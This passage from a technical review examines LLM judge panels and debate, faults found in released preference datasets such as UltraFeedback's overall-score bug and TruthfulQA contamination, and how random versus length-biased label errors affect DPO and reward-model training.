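The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less. Most of its lead came from the quality of its members. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, each member on its own beat GPT-4, and voting added at most 0.014 to the best member's kappa. On HotpotQA, Haiku alone did better than the panel. GPT-4 also did worse partly because of its prompt, since an instruction not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

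Voting helped more when the task was to rank whole models. The panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers. The panel's best members reached 0.883, and GPT-4 reached 0.817.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent the judges on a panel are. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

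For every judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for each item it got wrong and a 0 for each item it got right. The correlation between two judges' records is called φ. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. Averaged over all 36 pairs of judges, φ was 0.391 on MNLI. A formula from survey sampling turns this average into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

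If the votes of k judges each have variance v and correlation φ, their average has variance v[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives n = k/[1 + (k − 1)φ], the effective number of votes. For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges provide 1.96 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

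Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error rates on easy, medium and hard items but made their mistakes independently. The last column of the table gives the accuracy such a panel would reach.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Independent judges (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
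| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

RewardBench is the most relevant of the four because it is the only one that consists of preference pairs. On 1,000 of these pairs, the panel made 73 errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone made 45.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and that label was correct 90.9% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous labels would have been correct more than 99.9% of the time. If a pipeline accepted every unanimous label on a similar task, about one in eleven of those labels would be wrong.

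Some of these errors may be due to disputed reference labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of them came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which reduced the average φ to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the correlation, although some items may be hard for models and easy for people.

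Using models from different companies helped little. The average φ was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike. It lowered the number of effective votes on MNLI to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 models labeled items from the same three datasets but provided only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. When the goal was to reproduce the spread of human opinion on each item instead of the most common label, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

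### Why weighting the votes barely helps

A panel can give its better judges more weight. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy against the human labels, and also by the Dawid–Skene method from 1979, which estimates each judge's reliability from agreement among the judges. On MNLI, accuracy weighting gained 0.2 points and Dawid–Skene lost 1.3. The best result was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene closed 10.5% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges.

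Weighting can correct a label only if at least one judge got it right. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 280 items that the panel got wrong. To correct the other 229, the weights would have to favour the judges that were right, but those judges differ from item to item and the weights are fixed. Dawid–Skene can also overrate judges that share the same errors, because it estimates reliability only from the judges' agreement.

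A third method uses the correlations to choose the weights. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%, so Kohli considers it unstable.

Li and colleagues took panels of five or seven judges and replaced one or two of the most accurate with less accurate ones that made different errors. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But they chose and scored the panels on the same items, so part of the gain may be luck.

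### The average judge and the best judge

The early results and the nine-judge study are compatible, because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI. The panel scored 4.5 points above that average, but only 0.2 points above the best judge. Verga and colleagues likewise found that their panel beat its best member narrowly or not at all.

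In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) report a similar result for small models that marked answers against a reference. They tried every panel of three from their five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. Voting removes errors that only one judge makes, but when one judge is much better than the others, they can outvote it on items it gets right.

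The best judge in Kohli's study was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench, so a ranking from one task may not hold on another. Finding the best judge for a new task requires many human labels or known answers. With 200 checked pairs, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is more than half the difference between the panel and the best judge on RewardBench. A developer without such labels can reasonably use a panel to avoid relying on a bad judge.

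A panel offers less protection if its members share a preference that people don't have. In *LLMAdBench*, the two answers in a pair differ only in where an advertisement appears. People preferred ads marked as sponsored to come at the end of the answer, and unmarked ads to come late in the answer but before its end. Seven of the eight model judges preferred both kinds of ad at the end.

The eight judges, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with one another only moderately, with an average kappa of about 0.4. Their majority vote was significantly less accurate than Qwen3-8B, a small model, after DPO training on human choices from the same benchmark, even though the judges' moderate agreement might suggest that pooling their votes would help. The trained model matched 50.5% of human verdicts on marked ads and 55.8% on unmarked ones, with ties as a third option. Before training,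 it had scored lower than all eight judges. It learned from examples very similar to the test, so this result doesn't make it a better judge in general, but it does show that human labels supplied information missing from the combined votes of eight much stronger models.

### How debate differs from voting

Judges in a debate read one another's verdicts and reasons and can revise their own before the final decision, whereas judges in a vote see only the prompt and the answers. A judge that notices a wrong calculation can point it out to the others in a debate, but a vote counts only its verdict. However, a persuasive mistake can spread in the same way, and the final verdicts are no longer independent. In the Fellowship study, debate improved agreement with people on one test set and reduced it on two, which does not settle which effect is stronger.

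Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, studied how debate affects bias. A judge scores two answers, then a critic, whose prompt encourages it to disagree, comments on the verdict and gives its own. The judge then keeps or revises its scores, and the debate runs for up to three rounds. For position bias, the table shows the share of final verdicts on MT-Bench that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped.

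| Judge | Critic | Judge alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Same model | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Same model | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Same model | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Critic without position bias | 79.3% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Critic without position bias | 81.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% |

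With an ordinary critic, most of the drop in consistency came in the first round, and further debate did not reverse it. Consistency also fell when the researchers lengthened one answer, told the judge that most people preferred it, or asked the judge to reason before judging. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Some of the drop may instead be random, because a longer conversation gives a verdict more chances to change, and their measure counts every change.

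The critic in the last two rows was a Qwen model modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. Debating with it made GPT-4o-mini more consistent than it was alone. Llama's consistency rose only very slightly on MT-Bench, and on a second dataset it stayed lower than when Llama worked alone.

The same study tested a meta-judge, which reads several independent verdicts and the reasons for them, then either picks one or writes its own. Its consistency was usually within two percentage points of a single judge's. But with four verdicts to read, GPT-4o-mini kept the same verdict after a swap 81.9% of the time on MT-Bench, up from 79.3% when it judged alone.

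### When judges change their minds

A debate is useful if judges who are wrong change their verdicts more often than judges who are right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using claims about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments. They gave about half of the judges a true belief about the topic and the rest a false one. Each judge read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 for two competing claims and chose one of the claims. The judges then either voted or discussed their choices for three rounds.

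In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion mostly made judges conform. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, minority judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time.

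Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models and given different personas. A judge in the minority changed its answer 27.8% of the time when it was wrong and 11.1% when it was right. In panels of seven identical judges, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. Diversity seems to matter more than the number of judges, since Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from using seven instead of three. The accuracies are low because the researchers deliberately misled half the judges, so the direction of the changes is more informative for preference labelling than their size.

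Using different models didn't help in the debates run by Laddha and colleagues. Three small models judged whether an answer was correct, criticised one another and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. No debate beat its strongest member judging alone. Debates among copies of one model, either Phi-4-mini or Qwen3-4B, scored 0.7 to 0.8 points below that model alone, and the best debate between different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. One likely reason is that judging an answer right or wrong against a reference leaves little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread more easily than a useful argument.

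Judges have more information to exchange when they look for specific faults. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested panels that had to find the faulty steps in a model's reasoning. Majority voting found only 38% to 63% of the faults, because judges rarely flagged exactly the same step. It scored 9 to 26 points below deliberation on F1, a measure that combines the share of faults a panel finds with the share of its findings that are correct. But pooling every fault that any judge had flagged achieved most of deliberation's gain over majority voting, and beat deliberation in two of the six panels. A preference pipeline could have judges list the faults in each answer independently, then give the combined list to a final judge.

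## Faults found in released datasets

Tests of judges usually start from clean pairs and a known reference. The quality of a released dataset also depends on how people choose the prompts, how software stores the scores, and what rule turns the scores into pairs. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset labeled by GPT-4, had a problem at each of these steps, and a more accurate judge would not have prevented any of them.

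### How UltraFeedback turns ratings into pairs

*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (2024) describes a dataset meant to be larger and more varied than human annotators could supply. Its prompts come from public datasets and its answers from 17 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page lists 63,932 prompts and ratings for 24% of the possible combinations of prompt and model, or about four answers per prompt.

GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and gave a reason for each rating. It also critiqued the whole answer and gave it an overall score of up to 10. A copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, includes a prompt about using a program and a database to rank historical figures by influence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B, MPT-30B and Vicuna-33B answered it, and GPT-4 rated one of the answers 4 out of 5 for helpfulness.

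DPO needs pairs of answers, so developers "binarize" scored data, usually by pairing the highest-scoring answer with a random other one, much as in Tülu 3. The resulting pairs depend on which score they use.

### Top scores for bad answers

In 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes software for reviewing datasets, sorted the chosen answers by score and read some of those at the top. Several were clearly bad. The staff then displayed GPT-4's critiques and found highly negative comments beside the maximum score of 10. They soon identified hundreds of such cases and then narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. In a later edit of the account, the user dvilasuero wrote that the score was 10 in most of the cases.

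A bug in the UltraFeedback dataset's overall score placed the worst answers among the best. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a report filed for Argilla on the code-sharing site GitHub, states that the bug affected answers that had received the lowest score, 1. GPT-4 had recognised these answers as bad, as its critiques still showed.

Two thousand errors are less than 1% of roughly 256,000 answers, but binarization increases their effect. An answer wrongly given a 10 outscores almost any competitor, so nearly every error makes a bad answer the chosen one in its pair. If the 2,000 examples came from different prompts, they would spoil about 3% of the pairs. Argilla informed Hugging Face's H4 team, which had used the same scores in the training data for its chatbot Zephyr.

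Argilla began repairing the original dataset but trained its own model, Notus, before the repair was finished, using pairs rebuilt from the average of the four separate ratings, which the bug had not affected. An automatic comparison of these ratings with the overall scores could have revealed the fault, since an answer that averages 1.25 out of 5 should not have an overall score of 10. Reading a random sample of 100 pairs would probably have revealed it too, because at a rate of 3%, such a sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one bad case.

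The average of four whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 17 different values, so good answers to the same prompt will often tie. Djuhera and colleagues point out that some UltraFeedback pairs have the same score for both answers, which makes the choice between them arbitrary.

### Test questions in the training data

UltraFeedback's prompts caused a different problem. Some came from TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a model trained on UltraFeedback could later be evaluated on the same questions. Argilla's collection on Hugging Face includes a second version of the corrected dataset without the TruthfulQA prompts.

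Preference pairs that contain test questions may have good labels, but they can raise a model's test scores because the model has seen the questions. It is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from this. In experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, training on UltraFeedback raised a Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 50.3, while training on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming problems, raised it to 56.2. The score can evidently rise for other reasons, so a gain doesn't prove contamination, and a small gain doesn't rule it out.

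### Helpful or safe

A dataset with correct scores and clean prompts still has only one label per pair, even when different aims favour different answers. In the example of the neighbour's wifi, the answer that recommends an app follows the user's instruction, helps with the task and may be true. None of UltraFeedback's four ratings measures whether an answer could harm someone else, so GPT-4 could apply all four correctly and still prefer that answer.

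*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 workshop study, looked for signs of such a preference. It re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with reward models and counted how often the chosen answer scored higher.

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (trained without UltraFeedback) | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, 8B, overall score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8B, safety score | 45.2% |

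The last figure is below 50%, and random mistakes in the labels can't explain that. Suppose a scorer would agree with a share a of the labels if they were all correct, and a random share e of them has been reversed. Its measured agreement A is then

$$A-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\,(a-\tfrac12).$$

More label errors bring the measured agreement closer to 50%, but they can't push it below 50% as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Agreement falls below 50% only if the scorer tends to prefer the answers that the labels reject. ArmoRM's overall and safety scores also come from the same network, so the gap between them reflects what each score measures more than the model's general ability.

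This supports the study's conclusion that the labels contain a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety. The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the evidence for a difference between the scores, because with 500 pairs, chance alone would produce a result at least this far from 50% about once in 30 tries. Few pairs can involve an obvious conflict, since a safety classifier in the audit by Djuhera and colleagues rated 95–98% of the data in the datasets it covered as safe. If 5% of the 500 pairs involved a conflict, the labels went against safety in all of them, and the rest split evenly, agreement would still be 47.5%. The safety score may partly reflect a preference for caution or brevity in ordinary answers. Human judgements on pairs where helpfulness and safety conflict would show the compromise more directly.

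It matters to developers whether a disputed label is an error or a choice. Correcting a reversed score improves the dataset for everyone, while flipping a label that favours a helpful but risky answer improves it only for those who want a more cautious model.

### One reward model and five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues extended this kind of audit to five open datasets. They used FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, to score the chosen and rejected answers in every pair. It agreed with 70–80% of the labels in four datasets and with a higher share in Code-Preference-Pairs. They then dropped the pairs where it disagreed with the label and trained two models on the rest. The table gives the average score over 14 benchmarks, most of which have fixed answers or tests that a program can run.

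| Dataset | Size | Source of labels | Llama: all pairs | Llama: agreed pairs | Qwen: all pairs | Qwen: agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO (from Tülu 3) | 273,000 | Mostly GPT-4o | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | Several open datasets | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 | GPT-4 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 | People | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
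| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | Bugs inserted on purpose | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

The reward model disagreed with HelpSteer2's labels, which came from human ratings, about as often as it did with labels made by models. An agreement rate of 70–80% is therefore no sign that a model did the labelling, and it doesn't establish that models mislabel the other 20–30% of pairs. The comparison doesn't show that people label as badly as models, though, because HelpSteer2's pairs aren't a clean sample of human preferences. Djuhera and colleagues made the pairs by averaging five human ratings, two of which were for complexity and verbosity, so a needlessly long answer could win. The two answers in a pair also tended to have similar reward scores, which makes disagreement more likely.

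The reward model is not an answer key. If it and the labels made independent mistakes, 75% agreement could mean several things:

| Accuracy of the reward model | Share of correct labels implied by 75% agreement |
|---|---|
| 75% | 100% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 75% |

FsfairX's mistakes may not be independent of the datasets' mistakes, since it was trained partly on UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO also contains data from UltraFeedback. A reward model that has learned a dataset's errors will agree with them, which makes the labels look better than they are. The overlap doesn't seem to have had a large effect here. FsfairX did not agree noticeably more with UltraFeedback than with the other general datasets, and in *Helpful or Safe?*, Skywork-Reward-V2, which was not trained on UltraFeedback, agreed with 73% of the sample. People seem to agree with UltraFeedback's labels even less often.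 Djuhera and colleagues cite a figure of 59–68% from the dataset's builders.

Code-Preference-Pairs is a weak test of the audit, even though its labels are known by construction. Each rejected answer is meant to be a program with a deliberately inserted bug. But the chosen version also has comments explaining the code, and in some pairs the two programs work identically and differ only in those comments. A reward model that scores explained code higher could therefore agree with most of the labels without detecting any bugs.

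The retraining results are better evidence that the disagreements matter. Dropping the disputed pairs raised both models' averages by 0.5 to 1.5 points on all five datasets, despite leaving less training data. The largest gain was on the human-rated HelpSteer2. The gains show that the disputed pairs were less useful for training, but some may have been ties rather than errors. Dropping an equal number of random pairs for comparison would have made the result more convincing.

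### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues also used their scores to combine the five datasets into a new one, UltraMix. Llama 3.3 70B rated each prompt for quality and difficulty. The researchers kept a pair if its prompt was rated good or excellent and not very easy, and if FsfairX scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. They then removed from each dataset the quarter of pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen answers. For code they removed the lowest 80%, because code would otherwise have taken up too much of the mix. After they removed duplicate prompts, about 170,000 pairs remained.

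The first mix barely improved on TuluDPO overall for the Llama model and did worse on programming and instruction-following. The filters had removed too many ordinary requests for information and reasoning problems. The researchers added 17,000 pairs, mainly in mathematics and programming, and then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with high reward scores but only average prompts. The final mix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and 81% of them come from TuluDPO.

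| Training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Reward-model filter alone | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Prompt-quality filter alone | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Prompt quality and task balance, no reward-model filter | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| First mix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models, and the gain over all eight ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 points. This is a good result for a dataset curated without new human labels, and training costs about 30% less. But it is weaker evidence about the effect of wrong labels than it may seem, because 1.9 of Llama's 2.1 points came from the last 20,000 pairs, which the researchers added to restore a useful balance of tasks. The reward-model filter by itself did worse than unfiltered TuluDPO, although the same kind of filter had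 helped when they applied it to TuluDPO alone, probably because the mix of tasks changed along with the share of disputed labels.

The researchers also used the benchmarks to refine the recipe, adding data where the first mix was weak and then testing again on the same benchmarks. The results on other models show that the mix works for more than one architecture, but not that it would do equally well on new tests. TruthfulQA scores need particular caution because UltraMix includes some UltraFeedback data and no step in the recipe removes the TruthfulQA prompts. Llama's largest gain over TuluDPO was on that test, at 6.5 points. Without TruthfulQA, its average lead would still be 1.7 points, so contamination could explain only a small part of the improvement.

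### An audit that found almost no reversed labels

Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) report a very different figure in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to check 2,000 pairs drawn from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for faults in the chosen answer or in the order of the two answers. They report the wrong order in only 0.90% of pairs and conclude that the rankings are generally accurate.

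| GPT-4 Turbo's verdict | Pairs | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 92 | 4.62% |
| Chosen answer harmful | 194 | 9.74% |
| Chosen answer dishonest | 42 | 2.11% |
| Chosen answer unhelpful | 152 | 7.63% |
| Wrong order | 18 | 0.90% |
| Not listed | 1,502 | – |

The published rows add up to only 498 pairs, a quarter of the sample. The share with the wrong order is indeed 0.9% if the other 1,502 pairs were all free of faults, but 3.6% if GPT-4 Turbo returned usable verdicts on only the 498. The first possibility doesn't fit the number of pairs listed as "reasonable", which should then include most of the missing pairs.

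The design of the audit also kept the figure low. The prompt for GPT-4 Turbo included the statement that people had preferred the chosen answer, which may have made the model less likely to disagree. The model could give only one main fault per pair, so a pair whose chosen answer was both harmful and worse than the rejected one might count only as harmful. In one example, a user wants help stealing a bicycle, and the chosen answer is that the user hasn't explained the problem yet. GPT-4 Turbo classed it as unhelpful. The rejected answer fails to address the request in much the same way, and the label doesn't show which answer is better.

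The audit is not evidence that model labels are accurate, because people labelled HH-RLHF. It is useful here mainly as a contrast. FsfairX scored each answer without being given the label, so one answer ranked higher unless the scores tied. It would therefore disagree with many labels on near ties, even if those labels were defensible. GPT-4 Turbo was given the label first and needed a reason to dispute it. The gap between 1% and 25% comes partly from this difference in how the labels were checked and partly from the different data.

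An auditor's error rates are hard to interpret until the auditor itself has been tested. One test is to take pairs with known answers, reverse some of the labels, and count how many reversals the auditor catches and how many correct labels it disputes. If it caught one reversal in ten and never raised a false alarm, a reported rate of 0.9% would mean that about 9% of labels were wrong. If it disputed a quarter of correct labels, it would report a 25% error rate in a dataset with no errors. Neither audit included such a test. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) motivates its training method with an estimate that 20–40% of pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. That estimate is uncertain for the same reason, and the pairs it counts as inconsistent can include honest disagreement.

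### A mislabelled pair

Some labels can be checked without an auditor because the prompt specifies what counts as a correct answer. Cao, Xu and colleagues give an example of a labelling error from a dataset that reuses UltraFeedback's prompts with new answers and new labels, so the error did not come from GPT-4. The prompt describes a South Korean historical film and asks for its category from a numbered list. The answer must be only a number from 1 to 14, and the correct number is 13, for film.

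Both answers begin with 13 and add a short explanation, which breaks the rule in the instructions. The rejected answer stops there, but the chosen answer goes on to invent more texts and classify them, sometimes wrongly. A method that estimates during training how likely each label is to be right gave this label a probability of only 3.7%. The estimate depends on the model being trained, but here a reader can confirm from the instructions that the label is unlikely to be right.

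A second pair has the same fault. Its prompt is a question about which noun phrase "his" belongs to in a sentence about a man lifting a boy onto his shoulders. The rejected answer gives a short phrase, while the chosen one starts with a similar phrase, then adds a long list of unrelated sentences. The method estimated a 1.1% probability that this label was right.

In the film example, the two answers are identical for most of their explanation, and that shared opening cancels in the DPO loss. The loss then mainly contrasts stopping with continuing, and the answer that continues is labeled as preferred. A program that accepted only a bare number would have rejected both answers and removed the pair.

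## What faulty labels do to the trained model

The audits of released datasets disputed between 1% and 30% of labels, depending on the method. The share of disputed labels is a poor measure of the harm to the trained model, because a model can learn well from data with many random errors and badly from data with fewer errors that all favour the same kind of answer.

### Random errors weaken a preference

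Suppose a careful reader would prefer the better of two answers with probability P, and the labelling process then reverses each label with probability ε, regardless of what the pair contains. The better answer can end up marked as chosen in two ways. Either the reader preferred it and the label survived, with probability P(1 − ε), or the reader preferred the other answer and the label flipped, with probability (1 − P)ε. Together these give

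$$\tilde P=P(1-\varepsilon)+(1-P)\,\varepsilon=P(1-2\varepsilon)+\varepsilon.$$

If the better answer is preferred with probability P = 0.9 and a fraction ε = 0.2 of the labels are flipped at random, the observed probability falls to 0.74. The Bradley–Terry model turns a probability into a difference in scores by taking the log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)], so the flips reduce the difference from 2.20 to 1.05. The better answer still scores higher, as it does whenever fewer than half the labels flip.

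The same flip rate does more damage to strong preferences than to weak ones:

| True probability that the better answer wins | Log-odds without flips | Log-odds with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, no pair can have log-odds above 1.39, however clear the choice. A reward model trained on such labels would still score a dangerous answer below a good one, but only slightly below a mediocre one.

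DPO can make up for much of this loss of strength. Pan and colleagues show that a model trained all the way to the minimum of the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where π_w and π_l are the probabilities of an answer among the chosen and the rejected ones. If an answer is nine times as common among the chosen ones, 20% flips reduce the ratio to about 2.8. With β at 0.1, the formula raises that ratio to the tenth power, so even the weakened preference would change the model's behaviour greatly. Real training stops far short of this minimum.

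Random flips also raise the amount of data a model needs. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) analyses a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate ε, and finds that flips multiply the bound on the model's error by about 1/(1 − 2ε). That factor is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. Such errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting the flips would take about 2.8 times as much data at 20% and 25 times as much at 40%.

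### Errors in one direction can reverse it

Now take a judge that is also 80% accurate but makes most of its mistakes on one kind of pair. In a fifth of the pairs the better answer is the shorter one, and there the judge is right only 30% of the time. To reach 80% overall, it must be right on 92.5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 pairs, it makes as many mistakes as a judge that errs at random:

| Better answer | Pairs | Wrong labels, random errors | Wrong labels, bias towards length |
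|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 800 | 160 | 60 |
| Shorter | 200 | 40 | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

In the second row, the biased judge marks the worse answer as chosen in 70% of pairs, so adding more pairs labeled this way only strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking.

The harm can also spread to prompts where the judge made few mistakes. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it can fit these labels most simply by adding a bonus for length. Suppose every pair has the same gap in quality, worth q points, and the same gap in length, worth b points. When the better answer is longer, q + b must equal the log-odds of 92.5%, which are 2.51. When it is shorter, q − b must equal the log-odds of 30%, which are −0.85. These equations give q = 0.83 and b = 1.68, so the extra length adds about twice as much to the score as the extra quality. A language model trained against this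 reward model can then raise its score on every prompt by writing longer answers.

Training can amplify even a slight bias in the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about human annotators whose working conditions affect their judgments, considers a shift in the probability of preferring one answer from 0.50 to 0.53. This shift adds 0.12 to the difference in reward between the two answers. The model that maximises the usual objective with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. If both answers were equally likely before training, the favoured one would appear 77% of the time afterwards.

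Methods that correct for noisy labels often assume errors are random. Cao, Xu and colleagues use the flip formula with a separate error rate for each annotator, which allows for careless annotators but not for one who errs mainly on short answers. Real errors depend on the pair, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement than simple ones. It estimates that 6.1% of UltraFeedback's labels are noisy, well below the 20–40% that Cao, Xu and colleagues cite for modern datasets.

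### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compare the two kinds of error most directly in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In one series of runs they flipped labels at random, and in the other they flipped labels according to answer length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. The table shows how often the trained model's implicit reward ranked test pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

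| Flip rate | Random flips | Flips that favour shorter answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels according to length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The length-based results don't fall steadily, so differences of two or three points between runs probably mean little, but the contrast at 10% is far larger. The bias here favours short answers, whereas older judges favoured long ones, but the mechanism should be the same. Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO once the rate of length-based flips reached 20%. An earlier experiment in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr. DPO, found a similar effect from random flips. DPO's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the flip rate rose from 0%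 to 40%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used the graded ratings in HelpSteer2 to train reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a systematic bias to all the ratings barely changed the benchmark scores, because a constant excess cancels out. With random labels in a quarter of the data, the reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, close to its score on clean data. With random labels throughout, it scored 53.2%, which is roughly chance. Random labels lowered scores more on difficult chat and reasoning questions than on safety questions.

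A developer who tracks only a reward model's accuracy on test pairs would probably miss that faulty labels have shrunk the score difference between chosen and rejected answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. The average score difference halved at 16% swapped labels for the small model and 33% for the larger one. The flip formula predicts halving at about 19% for pairs with P = 0.9 and at 25% for nearly even pairs, so the small model's difference halved sooner than predicted and the larger model's later. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped.

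As the labels got noisier, the reward models also relied more on length. For the small model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were swapped. This suggests random errors can indirectly create a bias, because a model that learns less about quality may rely more on surface features.

Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the training labels were swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks. The faulty reward model's own scores for its chosen answers still rose as the number of answers increased, so they did not reveal the problem.

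In a further test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the widest gap in score left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the pairs with the narrowest gap nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because model judges make many of their errors on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in the selected group. A judge that is right on 60% of close pairs still gives the model a weak training signal in the right direction, and none of the experiment's seven conditions tested this.

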